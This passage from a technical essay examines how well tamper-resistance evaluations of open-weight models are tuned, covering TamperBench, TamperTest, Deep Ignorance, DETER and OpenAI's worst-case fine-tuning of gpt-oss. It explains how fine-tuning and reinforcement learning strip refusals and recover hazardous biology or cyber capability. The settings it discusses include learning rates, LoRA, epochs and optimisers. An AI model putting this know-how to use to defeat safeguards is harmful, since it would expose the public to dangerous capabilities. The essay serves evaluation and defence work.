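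Triplet is a defence that trains the model to give harmful prompts similar internal representations, so that it can't respond to them in detail. The February abstract of *TamperBench* calls it "a leading alignment-stage defense", and an abstract of the same title for a workshop at the ICLR conference describes it as often the most robust. This praise was based on average scores, and even in February the most effective attack on the Triplet model scored only 0.01 below the most effective attack on the undefended model. The KDD abstract no longer singles out Triplet and concludes that current defences largely fail against tuned attacks.

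The TAR result went in the opposite direction, for unclear reasons. The KDD toolkit has its own implementations of TAR and Triplet, whereas the February tests used the developers' released weights. The last two rows may therefore compare different versions of each model, so they are weaker evidence than the Qwen rows.

In a separate experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the team tested how much a bigger search would help by running three searches of 70 trials each. The first used the default LoRA attack with 64 examples. The second also let the program choose SGD or AdaFactor as the optimiser instead of AdamW. The third used 3,000 examples.

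The extra optimisers gave no gain. The best trials still used AdamW, with about the same balance of harmfulness and general ability as before. This is only weak evidence against the other two optimisers, particularly SGD, which usually needs much higher learning rates than AdamW and was unlikely to do well if the upper limit stayed at 0.001. The choice of optimiser mattered a good deal in "Long training at one learning rate: the Deep Ignorance models". More data did help. The strongest trials reached a harmfulness score of about 0.7 at similar levels of general ability, though some of the increase may have come with a loss of capability.

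TamperBench plots every trial's score in order for these three searches. The main results show only the selected trial for each model and attack, so a reader can't tell from them whether 20 trials would have found an equally harmful result or 80 would have found a more harmful one.

LoRA did better here than in the comparisons in the section on adapters. With the same harmful data, it matched or beat full-weight training on 14 of the 21 models, with similar or better general ability. Removing refusals needs little capacity, and the utility constraint favours the method that does less damage to other skills. Biderman and colleagues had found that method to be LoRA in most of their experiments. An assessor who only wants to know whether a model's refusals can survive fine-tuning could reasonably start with LoRA.

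### What the benchmark leaves open

The harmfulness score mainly reflects a model's willingness to answer. A model that already knows a subject scores higher once it stops refusing, but the attacks aren't designed to teach it new expertise, and the score would not show whether they had done so. *TamperBench* also excludes models whose developers removed dangerous material from the training data. Those models need a different test.

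Small models can look safer than larger versions are likely to be. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.69 and Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.83, although they refused almost equally often (15% and 12% of the time). The smaller model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing. TamperBench tested no model above 8 billion weights, so it doesn't show whether its settings would suit the much larger models that people worry about most.

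TamperBench ran no hyperparameter search for one of its nine attacks, the embedding attack, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and optimises a few extra numerical inputs that go in with the prompt. A single run took about as long as a whole 40-trial search, so the team used one published configuration. The attack raised harmfulness only modestly on the 7- and 8-billion-weight models, but because it got only one trial, this result can't be compared fairly with those of attacks that got 40.

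The fine-tuning searches cover a wide range of training settings but a narrow range of data. Zloczower and colleagues, by contrast, used 9,000 harmful examples but tried only three learning rates. An adversary can train for a long time on plenty of data and also search widely over settings, so both sets of results could be too low.

Once the program selects the winning trial, the team does not retrain it with new seeds. This matters little for a worst-case estimate, since an attacker can keep a lucky run, but it matters more when comparing models, because a gap of a few hundredths may come from the seed. The team likewise doubts that the small differences between the undefended 7- and 8-billion-weight models are statistically significant.

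*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, a September 2026 paper on a defence called VaccineBooster, reports that the attacked model kept 20% of its refusals in one run and 40% in another run of the same configuration. A separate rating of how harmful the answers were barely changed, at 0.315 and 0.329. The three defences compared in the paper spanned 12.5 points on an overall resilience score, but repeat runs of a single configuration differed by 9, so the researchers declined to rank them. Rerunning each winning trial three times would add less than a tenth to the compute needed for a 40-trial search.

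### TamperTest: one learning rate, scored along the way

Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, propose a simpler benchmark with a different aim. They point out that a model whose safeguards hold for 400 steps is more resistant than one whose safeguards fail at step 50, even if both end up in the same state. TamperBench searches over the number of steps along with the other settings, so its final score doesn't show this difference.

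TamperTest trains all the weights for 500 steps and tests the model every 100 steps. Safety is the share of questions it gets wrong on the biology part of WMDP, and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The overall score is the area under their product:

TRI = ∫ safety(t) × capability(t) dt

TRI stands for tamper resistance integral, and t is the training step. The published scores are evidently averages over the training run. A model that correctly answered 60% of the biology questions and 70% of the general ones throughout the run would score (1 − 0.6) × 0.7 = 0.28.

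Multiplying the two gives a low score to a defence that ruins the model. TAR came last of the 11 models, at 0.145, because its general ability collapsed. But the score can reward a small model for never having known much biology, because such a model counts as safe from the first step. This may be part of the reason Qwen3-1.7B came second, ahead of every 8-billion-weight model.

The more serious limitation for an assessor is that every run uses a learning rate of 0.00002. This is close to the rate O'Neill and colleagues recommend for full-weight fine-tuning of ordinary models, but if a defence shifts the best rate, the model can score well by resisting a badly tuned attack.

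Dahlgren and Muhamed argue that their scores are stable across attack settings and so reflect the model itself. They tried four kinds of training data, but the only training setting they varied was batch size, and only on Llama-3.1-8B. Halving it from 8 to 4 lowered that model's score from 0.314 to 0.292. This drop of 0.022 is small next to the full range of 0.145 to 0.358, as they say, but it is larger than the gap between second and fifth place in their ranking. Varying batch size is also a weak test of stability, because batch size usually matters far less than the learning rate.

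## Long training at one learning rate: the Deep Ignorance models

TAR and RepNoise both try to suppress something a model has already learned. A developer can instead remove the dangerous material from the pretraining data, the body of text a model first learns from. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject rather than recover knowledge it already has. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models on filtered data and attacked them with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted the attacks far better than models with other safeguards. But the attacks, though unusually long, apparently all used the same learning rate.

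### Filtering biology out of the training data

The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. To remove dual-use biology (research that could help people do harm as well as good) from the training data, they flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The strong filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total. The weak filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens. For the last 50 billion, a small classifier judged the full text of each flagged document, and the filter dropped only about 5%.

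O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on the biology part of WMDP. They had noticed that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they removed 405 questions that three other models could all answer from the options alone, leaving 868. On these, the unfiltered model scored 43.2%, the strongly filtered one 34.7% and the weakly filtered one 33.9%. In a second format, the model sees each option separately, and the one it rates most probable counts as its answer. The filtered models scored at about chance level in this format.

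Filtering lowered the score on the 868 questions by only about nine points, so an attack that scores three points below its potential misses a third of the recoverable loss.

For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This safeguard trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of text on a restricted subject. The team then fine-tuned all the models for two epochs on scientific papers about the filtered topics. The filtered models were the most resistant to this fine-tuning in both question formats.

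A second experiment gives better evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with ordinary Wikipedia text instead of the biology papers. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same. The Wikipedia text can hardly teach dual-use biology, but it can disrupt a safeguard that hides what a model already knows. The filtered models therefore seem to have had little hidden knowledge of dual-use biology.

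### How long 10,000 steps is

O'Brien and colleagues compared their attack with ten earlier studies that had tried to elicit dual-use biology capabilities from models with at least a billion parameters. Their attack used the most steps and the most distinct examples. The table shows four of the eleven studies. The last column is steps multiplied by batch size, which gives the number of examples the model processed, counting repeats.

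| Study | Distinct examples | Batch size | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The new attack was ten times as long as the one by Qi and colleagues in steps, and two and a half times as long in examples. The figures for each study are maximums that may come from different experiments, so the last column may overstate the length of the earlier attacks. The row for Tamirisa and colleagues reflects the conference version of their paper, not the longer attacks in the first version. The comparison leaves out OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss because OpenAI had not published their length.

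Two formulas connect the different measures of length:

steps = epochs × distinct examples / batch size

tokens = steps × batch size × tokens per example

Two epochs of 80,000 examples at a batch size of 16 take 10,000 steps. At about 1,900 tokens per example, this matches the 305 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues report. The same two epochs would take 1,250 steps at a batch size of 128 and 160,000 at a batch size of 1, though the model would read the same text. A claim that a model "resisted 10,000 steps" means little without the batch size, the number of distinct examples, and the learning rate.

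### Four runs and one rate

O'Brien and colleagues attacked each model four times, twice with full-weight training and twice with LoRA. They report one learning rate for these attacks, 0.00002, and mention no search over rates and no separate rate for LoRA. They did tune a different kind of attack, which alters the model's internal activations instead of its weights. They also tried mixing Wikipedia text into the fine-tuning data, which didn't help.

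For full-weight training, 0.00002 is a sensible learning rate, close to the 0.00003 that O'Neill and colleagues recommend. It may still be somewhat low for a run this long. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best full-weight rate rose about 2.6-fold for every tenfold increase in training tokens, and one epoch here has about ten times as many tokens as their largest dataset. This is weak evidence because it extrapolates from four business datasets to a very different task.

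The LoRA runs are more doubtful, since LoRA's best learning rate is usually at least ten times the best rate for full-weight training. Plain LoRA also did badly on Gemma at the rate used here. However, the Gemma runs lasted only about 1,600 steps, and the longer training here must have partly made up for the low rate.

A side experiment also gives slight evidence that the attacks could have been stronger. On models pretrained with deliberately false biology, the team found that a learning-rate warm-up made the attacks more stable and slightly more successful. They report the warm-up only for that experiment, which suggests that the main attacks ran without one.

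None of this contradicts O'Brien and colleagues, who write that they did their best to make the attacks strong, that such tests give only a lower bound on the worst case, and that different attacks would probably recover more capability.

### Whether more steps can make up for a low rate

More training steps can make up for a low learning rate, up to a point. In the two-weight example from the section on learning rates, the shallow weight covered 63% of the distance to its minimum in 100 steps at a rate of 0.01. At 0.001, it needs 1,000 steps to get equally far. Something similar holds for Adam. It moves each weight by at most about the learning rate in each step, so the sum of the rates over a run roughly limits how far a weight can move. That sum is 0.2 for 10,000 steps at a constant 0.00002, the same as for 1,000 steps at 0.0002.

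O'Neill and colleagues showed the effect on a real model by comparing two learning-rate schedules. A cosine schedule, which lowers the rate towards zero, has about half the summed rate of a constant schedule with the same peak. They trained Qwen3-8B with LoRA. At a rate of 0.0001, a tenth of the best rate, the weights moved too little, and switching from cosine to constant lowered the loss in all six comparisons, by 0.0175 nats on average. At the best rate, the extra movement from the same switch raised the loss by 0.045 nats.

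Making up for a low learning rate with longer training takes a lot of compute, though, because a rate that is ten times too low needs ten times as many steps to make the same progress. The assessor also needs text for those steps. O'Brien and colleagues had about 152 million tokens, so a run ten times as long would have meant 20 epochs instead of two, and a model learns less from repeated text than from new text. When the rate is too high, extra steps don't help. At a learning rate of 0.003, the constant-rate runs by O'Neill and colleagues ended with a loss 1.7 to 5.0 nats above that of their own best checkpoint.

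A short sweep of learning rates would have taken much less compute than longer training. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. Testing five rates at a tenth of the full length would take about eight and a half hours, half as long as one more full run. The best rate in the sweep should be a reasonable guide for the full run, since the best rate changes little as the dataset grows.

### The mean of four runs and the best of four

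O'Brien and colleagues plot the mean score of the four attacks and shade one standard deviation on either side. The mean estimates the score an adversary would get by choosing one of the attacks at random. A worst-case estimate, as in the TAR retest, must use the highest score.

With only four runs, a reader can partly reconstruct that maximum. If m is the mean and s the standard deviation (calculated in the usual way, dividing by three), the highest score must lie in this range:

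m + 0.5s ≤ highest score ≤ m + 1.5s

Measured in standard deviations, the best of four runs is closest to the mean when three runs tie and the fourth falls behind, and farthest above it when one run does well and the other three tie below it. Suppose three attacks on a filtered model leave it at 34% and the fourth raises it to 42%. The mean is 36% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so the shaded band ends at 40%. A reader would conclude that the filter had mostly held, although one attack had recovered nearly all of the nine points that filtering had removed.

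The example is invented, and the real runs may have differed much less. The seed greatly affected the results of attacks on TAR, but a model that was never trained on a subject should behave more like an ordinary model, which usually gives similar results across repeat runs.

Averaging full-weight and LoRA runs together is a separate problem. If LoRA trained at a poor learning rate, its two runs lower the mean, and the gap between the methods widens the shaded band. Part of the band may be a consistent difference between the two methods, though readers tend to interpret such bands as random noise. Separate curves for full-weight training and LoRA would have shown any such difference.

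Averaging is easier to defend when the aim is to compare safeguards, because one lucky run affects a mean less than it affects a maximum. O'Brien and colleagues were mainly making such a comparison. Even the maximum of their four runs, though, would have covered only one learning rate. (The section "How many trials and seeds a search needs" gives a formula for how the expected maximum grows with the number of runs.)

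### How far the result reaches

Better tuning probably would not change the ranking. The learning rate that left the filtered models comparatively ignorant was high enough to undo circuit breaking with only Wikipedia text, so the attack was clearly working. A better rate would presumably have undone circuit breaking sooner as well. The size of the filtered models' lead is less certain. The team puts it at more than tenfold, but better tuning could shrink it, because the attack had more left to gain on the filtered models than on those whose circuit breaking it had already undone.

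The settings that undid circuit breaking also weren't necessarily good for teaching a new subject, where a low learning rate or a small adapter limits learning the most. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the filtered models would have learned at a higher rate, with a separate learning rate for LoRA, or over more epochs.

The low scores also apply only to knowledge stored in the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. No combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

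In the conference version of the paper, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) call 10,000 steps "not a very large amount", because extra steps cost an adversary little. They expect good training data to be the real obstacle, since WMDP's developers reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and questions. If they are right, an adversary with a fixed supply of text would have good reason to spend its remaining effort on tuning hyperparameters.

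### When repeating the data helps

An assessor who runs short of text can go through it again. Whether this helps depends on what the training has to achieve.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained three base models on long worked solutions to problems in maths, coding and other subjects. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200, with one example per update, and varied the number of distinct examples. The table gives the average percentage of hard maths and science questions each model answered correctly.

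| Epochs | Distinct examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 15.0 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 37.6 | 25.7 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 30.4 | 12.4 |

An assessor who trained Olmo3-7B for one epoch on all 51,200 examples would have reported less than half the score the model reached when trained for the same number of steps on a small part of the data. Kopiczko and colleagues chose each model's learning rate using one-epoch runs, so a poorly tuned learning rate doesn't explain the low one-epoch score.

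Much of the gain came from learning to finish answers within the length limit. Olmo3-7B did so only 24% of the time after one epoch, but about 89% of the time after 32. Training on solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as training on correct ones. The researchers suggest that repetition mostly brought out abilities the models already had, which is what many safety tests try to do.

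Too much repetition, however, lowered performance. Qwen3-4B's score peaked at eight epochs and had fallen by more than half by 128. Kopiczko and colleagues propose stopping when the model predicts nearly every token of its training data correctly. That works for Olmo3-7B, whose score levels off at that point, but Qwen3-4B scored highest when it predicted 96% of the tokens correctly and was already getting worse at 99.9%.

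O'Neill and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, which is to train for about two epochs and then use new data. When they replaced repeated passes over 5,000 examples with fewer passes over 10,000, keeping the total number of examples processed constant, validation loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. The two groups disagree partly about what to measure. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw validation loss rise with repetition, but scores on real questions went up.

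Repeating training data can also reduce a model's general ability to the lowest level a utility constraint allows. In one full-weight run by O'Neill and colleagues, a score for following general instructions fell from 0.73 after two epochs to 0.34 after eight. Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating 200 examples caused less forgetting than training for the same number of steps on new ones, so the damage isn't inevitable, and an assessor has to measure it at each training length.

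Neither group studied a subject that was missing from pretraining, so two epochs may or may not have been enough for the Deep Ignorance models. More epochs might have helped the models remember the facts in the fine-tuning text, but couldn't have taught them facts that the text leaves out.

If more training can help or hurt, the assessor needs a way to decide when to stop. One way is to score the model at many checkpoints on a separate set of held-out questions of the same kind, and keep the best checkpoint. Choosing on the final test questions would inflate the result. On 868 questions with a score near 35%, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so the best of many checkpoints can easily look a point or two better than it is. Held-out questions are also a safer guide than validation loss.

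### DETER: a search for each model

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) chose the learning rate much more carefully when testing filtered models, but they worked on a far smaller scale, with models of 113 million to 1.03 billion weights. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their filter removed the documents that were most heavily medical, up to 20% of all tokens.

They also wanted to improve on filtering. In their method, called DETER, every 50 ordinary pretraining steps come with one step in the wrong direction, on some of the removed medical text. In its simplest form, that step is:

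θ → θ + cη g(θ)

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the medical text, η is the current learning rate and c sets the strength of the step. Because of the plus sign, this step makes the model worse at predicting medical text, while the ordinary steps maintain its other abilities.

To measure resistance, Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model on medical papers from the PubMed database. They counted the tokens it needed to reach parity, meaning the same loss on held-out PubMed text as a model pretrained without any filter. For every model and seed, they tried a range of learning rates and kept the one that reached parity fastest. Based on separate tests, they chose a warm-up of three steps for AdamW and none for Muon, the optimiser in their main experiments. The table gives millions of tokens to parity, averaged over three seeds. RMU, a safeguard applied after pretraining, pushes the model's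 internal representations of the subject towards a random direction.

| Model size | Filtering only | Filtering and RMU | DETER | DETER relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 3.05 times |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 4.07 times |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 1.58 | 13.53 times |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.09 | 20.36 times |

This procedure is close to a worst-case test because it takes the best result over learning rates and averages only over seeds. In every case the best rate lay inside the range tested, and the rates on either side reached parity more slowly or not at all.

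The search also showed that a safeguard sometimes changes the best learning rate for attacking a model, a question Lee and colleagues had left open. Among the models that Glarou and Jaggi pretrained with AdamW, the best rate against filtering alone was 0.0005 at both sizes they tried, while the best rate against DETER was 0.001. Reusing 0.0005 on the DETER models would have overstated their resistance. Among the models pretrained with Muon, the best rates were mostly the same.

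A small change in how the attack begins could alter the large ratios considerably, because their denominators are only a few steps. Each step covers 40,960 tokens, so the filtered model with 1.03 billion weights reached parity in two or three steps and the DETER model in about 51. Even the DETER model's 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the tokens it was pretrained on. Glarou and Jaggi also pretrained each model only once, so the three seeds don't show how much a second pretraining run would differ.

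### Why the two results don't conflict

Filtering withstood 10,000 steps in one study and about three in the other, but the studies measured very different things.

| | Deep Ignorance | DETER |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion weights | 0.11 to 1.03 billion |
| Filtered subject | Dual-use biology | Medicine |
| Fine-tuning text | 305 million tokens, two epochs | Up to 16 million tokens, one pass |
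| Measure | Questions answered correctly | Loss on PubMed text |
| Learning rate | One value | Best of several for each model and seed |
| Summary | Mean of four runs | Fastest rate, then mean of three seeds |

The measure probably matters most. A model can quickly lower its loss on PubMed text by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, without learning much medicine. Glarou and Jaggi's own figures support this. Before fine-tuning, the filtered model with 521 million weights had a loss on correct answers to medical questions that was 1.37 nats higher than the unfiltered model's. By the time it matched the unfiltered model on PubMed text, that gap had grown to 1.54 nats.

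Reaching parity is therefore much easier than recovering the missing knowledge, and the ratio of the two studies' token counts is meaningless. DETER is better evidence on how to tune an attack than on how long the effects of filtering last.

### Matching the optimiser

Glarou and Jaggi fine-tuned each model with the same optimiser that was used to pretrain it. They cite two earlier papers which found that switching optimisers weakens fine-tuning, and they confirmed that AdamW worked more slowly than Muon on their Muon-pretrained models.

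AdamW adjusts the step for each weight separately, whereas Muon computes the step for a whole weight matrix together. Muon splits the averaged gradient M into directions and their strengths, M = UΣVᵀ, then discards the strengths Σ and uses UVᵀ, which makes the update equally strong in every direction. It isn't clear why a model should respond better to the optimiser it started with.

O'Neill and colleagues found hardly any such effect in the opposite case. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-8B with Muon and with AdamW, running a separate sweep for each. On all four datasets, Muon's best loss was equal to AdamW's or lower by at most 0.012 nats, and the task scores were about level. Qwen's developers probably pretrained the model with a form of Adam. If so, the mismatch did almost no harm once the learning rate was right.

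Muon did best at about a third of AdamW's learning rate, though, and its loss rose steeply above that. An assessor who switches optimisers but keeps the old rate could easily mistake a tuning error for a mismatch.

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained the Deep Ignorance models with Adam, so attacking them with AdamW would not raise this problem. But some leading open-weight models, including the Kimi K2 series, were pretrained with Muon, and TamperBench's main searches use only AdamW. For a Muon-pretrained model, at least one trial with Muon, at a learning rate chosen for that optimizer, seems worth running.

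### Retesting filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues also retested a model with 1.7 billion weights that another team had pretrained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. They tuned their attacks on it, using five epochs of 3,900 examples, and found it only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than an unfiltered version. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from particular documents, but not for a general willingness to comply, which it can pick up almost anywhere.

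Other researchers can check the main result using the released models. The collection contains 18 models and checkpoints saved during their training, according to EleutherAI's page for the unfiltered model, *deep ignorance unfiltered*. Sweeping the learning rate separately for full-weight training and LoRA, and reporting the best run for each, would show how much of the resistance depends on the rate of 0.00002.

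## OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They found that it stayed below OpenAI's threshold for high risk. Their results contributed to the decision to release the model, whereas most of the tests described so far had no bearing on a release. The finding depends on how well they trained the model, and they published very little about how they chose their training settings.

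### How the test worked

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but has machine-learning expertise, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing. Some attackers would only want to remove refusals, while more sophisticated ones would also teach the model new skills, so the team trained for each aim separately. To remove refusals, they added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. To raise capability, they rewarded it for solving specialist tasks using tools. They trained the biology version with a web browser and the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string of text.

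The team compared gpt-oss mainly with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below "High" capability. In biology, a model with High capability could give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. The team also used three open-weight models for comparison: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology benchmarks and scored lower on the other three. It usually did better than the other open models, though often only slightly. It scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). No model, including o3, could complete any of five simulated network attacks unaided. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even "robust fine-tuning"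 had not brought gpt-oss to High capability in either field.

### What OpenAI disclosed about tuning

| Training | Published detail about tuning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | "Mild hyperparameter tuning" | Refusals near 0%, general ability maintained |
| Biology | Score curves from one run | Substantial gains on many benchmarks |
| Cybersecurity | Early stopping on Cybench, a separate set of challenges | Slight gain, within the margin of error |
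| Cybersecurity, supervised | Two ways of preparing the data | No gain |

Early stopping, which ends a run or picks a checkpoint by its score on held-out tasks, can't make up for a learning rate that was wrong from the start.

Wallace and colleagues give no learning rates, batch sizes or numbers of steps in their August 2025 paper. They also don't say how many runs or seeds they used, what range of settings they tried, or whether they trained all the weights or an adapter. According to the model card, after outside feedback the team checked with other OpenAI researchers which hyperparameters would give the best performance and changed theirs "when necessary". It isn't clear from either document what changed or whether the scores rose as a result.

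The team gives three reasons why they might have under-elicited the model. Their training data was small and narrow, the software around the model was simple, and reinforcement learning may not bring out knowledge that further pretraining would supply. They don't mention insufficient hyperparameter tuning, which is a little surprising because they needed some tuning even to remove refusals without damaging general ability, and that is usually easier than eliciting a capability.

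They measured another kind of effort much more carefully. An attacker can let the model try the same challenge again and again, so the team fitted a curve to the percentage of professional-level challenges solved within k attempts:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success in a single attempt, and α allows for attempts that tend to fail together. OpenAI estimated from this curve that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. A reader can therefore use the curve to judge what an attacker would gain by running the same model more often. The paper has no comparable curve for retraining the model with different settings.

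There are still reasons to think the reinforcement learning was reasonably well tuned. OpenAI used the same training system that it uses for its reasoning models, and gpt-oss had already been through similar training, so the team presumably began with settings that had worked on closely related models. A mistake as large as the one in the Gemma example, where a poor learning rate cut the score by more than half, seems unlikely.

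Biology scores rose during the run, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the removal of refusals and the use of the browser. The settings were evidently good enough to make the model more willing to answer and better at using a tool, but the scores are weaker evidence that the settings were good enough to teach it much biology.

### Whether supervised fine-tuning could have helped

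The supervised runs are the clearest example of a null result with little documentation. An internal model, a forerunner of o3, attempted the easier challenges, and the team trained gpt-oss on its successful solutions. In a second version, gpt-oss first reworded each message to make the training text closer to what it would have written itself. Neither version improved the score. Wallace and colleagues say they investigated this approach only briefly and found it "minimally effective".

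This result shows only that these two datasets didn't help at the settings the team used, not that supervised fine-tuning can't make gpt-oss better at hacking. Several causes could have produced it. If the learning rate was too low, the model hardly changed and so scored about the same as before. If the rate was too high, training would have increasingly damaged the model. Early stopping (assuming the team used it for these runs too) would then have picked a checkpoint from near the beginning, which would also score about the same as the original. A model that had nothing left to learn from the data would give the same flat result.

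To tell these cases apart, a reader would need scores at several learning rates, with the best rate inside the range tested. The training loss would show whether the model had learned to reproduce the solutions. If the loss fell substantially at several rates but the score stayed flat at every one, the data would be the likely cause. Repeat runs would also help, since the team warn that some of their confidence intervals are several percentage points wide.

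Kopiczko and colleagues showed in their repetition experiments that the numbers of solutions and epochs also matter. But they trained base models, whereas gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning, so it probably had less to gain.

Even a thorough null result in cybersecurity would be weak evidence about biology, where the team report no purely supervised runs. gpt-oss was most capable in biology, and OpenAI had filtered some hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining data. Supervised training on long texts can teach missing facts much faster than reinforcement learning, which provides very little information per attempt.

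Wallace and colleagues have some indirect evidence that there was little to recover. They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had seen about twice as much biology in pretraining. After they removed both models' refusals, the two did about equally well on biology. They suggest that an attacker might therefore get no quick gains from further pretraining on the subject. This inference is reasonable, but comparing two finished models gives much weaker evidence than training gpt-oss on the missing material would.

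### Why cybersecurity training did so little

Wallace and colleagues attribute the small gains in cybersecurity to factors other than tuning. The released model never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals couldn't help. Browsing didn't help much either, because even after training, the model made no attempt to browse 74% of the time and found useful information by browsing only 4% of the time.

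The model usually failed because of weaknesses in general agentic skill, the ability to carry out a long task in many steps, rather than in hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, overlooked hints and abandoned promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on agentic skills, so the team weren't surprised that training on a few hundred more challenges added little.

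The explanation is plausible, and the points about refusals and browsing hold up well even if the tuning was poor. The list of failures is less conclusive, because a badly tuned run leaves the old weaknesses in place. Finding them afterwards doesn't show that they would remain after better training.

For the release decision, this uncertainty probably matters less in cybersecurity than in biology. Better tuning might have closed the three-point gap to o3, but OpenAI considered even o3 well below High capability in cybersecurity, and no model completed a simulated attack unaided.

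The margin for error was smaller in biology. METR (2025), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes o3 as close to the High threshold. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, which asks the model to find errors in laboratory procedures, so a few extra points on that test could have mattered a lot. OpenAI has not published the scores that would count as High, so outsiders cannot work out how much under-elicitation it would have taken to change the verdict.

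### The reason for withholding detail

Wallace and colleagues say they shared only high-level details because a fuller account could help attackers. They judged that sharing this much was worth the risk, and they kept the fine-tuned weights private.

This is a good reason to withhold the datasets and perhaps the training tasks. It is less convincing for the number of runs and seeds, or for whether the best learning rate was at the edge of the range tested. An attacker with the budget that the team assumed could afford a sweep of learning rates anyway. (What assessors ought to disclose is a subject for "What counts as a reasonable tuning search for an assessor".)

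### Comparison models that received no training

OpenAI also based its case for release on marginal risk, the danger that gpt-oss would add to what people could already do with other open models. The comparison was uneven because the team trained gpt-oss to be dangerous but did not do the same with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It did use adversarial prompts to get around those models' refusals.

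Let G be the score of gpt-oss after the team's fine-tuning and G* the best score it could reach. Let R be the untrained score of a rival and R* the best that fine-tuning could get from it. The measured lead is G − R, while the lead that matters is G* − R*. The difference between them is:

(G − R) − (G* − R*) = (R* − R) − (G* − G)

The measured lead is too large if fine-tuning would raise the rival's score by more than better fine-tuning would raise gpt-oss's. Suppose fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 60 and a rival that hasn't been fine-tuned scores 57, a lead of three points. If the rival could reach 63 with fine-tuning and gpt-oss could reach 62 with better fine-tuning, gpt-oss is actually one point behind. But if gpt-oss could reach 68, its true lead is five points, and the test has understated the risk that its release would add.

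Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the rival models, and they expect most differences in set-up to favour gpt-oss. They are probably right, since they gave gpt-oss a lot of training and the rivals none. The comparison therefore tends to exaggerate the marginal risk of gpt-oss, which makes OpenAI's conclusion that this risk was small more credible.

The claim that gpt-oss did not reach High capability has no such margin of safety, because it compares gpt-oss with a fixed threshold rather than with the rivals' scores. Any shortfall in tuning therefore makes the model look safer than it is.

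The comparison also depended on which models were included. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out too late for SecureBio's analysis, so OpenAI relied on its own follow-up tests to show that these models were competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss.

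Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone. A series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each developer adds only a little to what is already available.

### What the outside reviewers checked

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method, and limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days. The reviewers initially saw an early draft and results from o4-mini, because OpenAI had tried the method on that model first. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR made 17 of the 22 and has published an account of its part, which OpenAI had the right to approve under a nondisclosure agreement.

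METR marked six of its recommendations as highly urgent, including training on data closer to ProtocolQA, reporting refusal rates before and after fine-tuning, and plotting how scores rise with more computation at test time. METR considers that OpenAI carried out five of the six and only partly addressed the sixth, which was about clear criteria for High capability. None of the six concerned learning rates, seeds or the number of runs, so the hyperparameter check in the model card must have come from a less urgent METR suggestion or from another reviewer.

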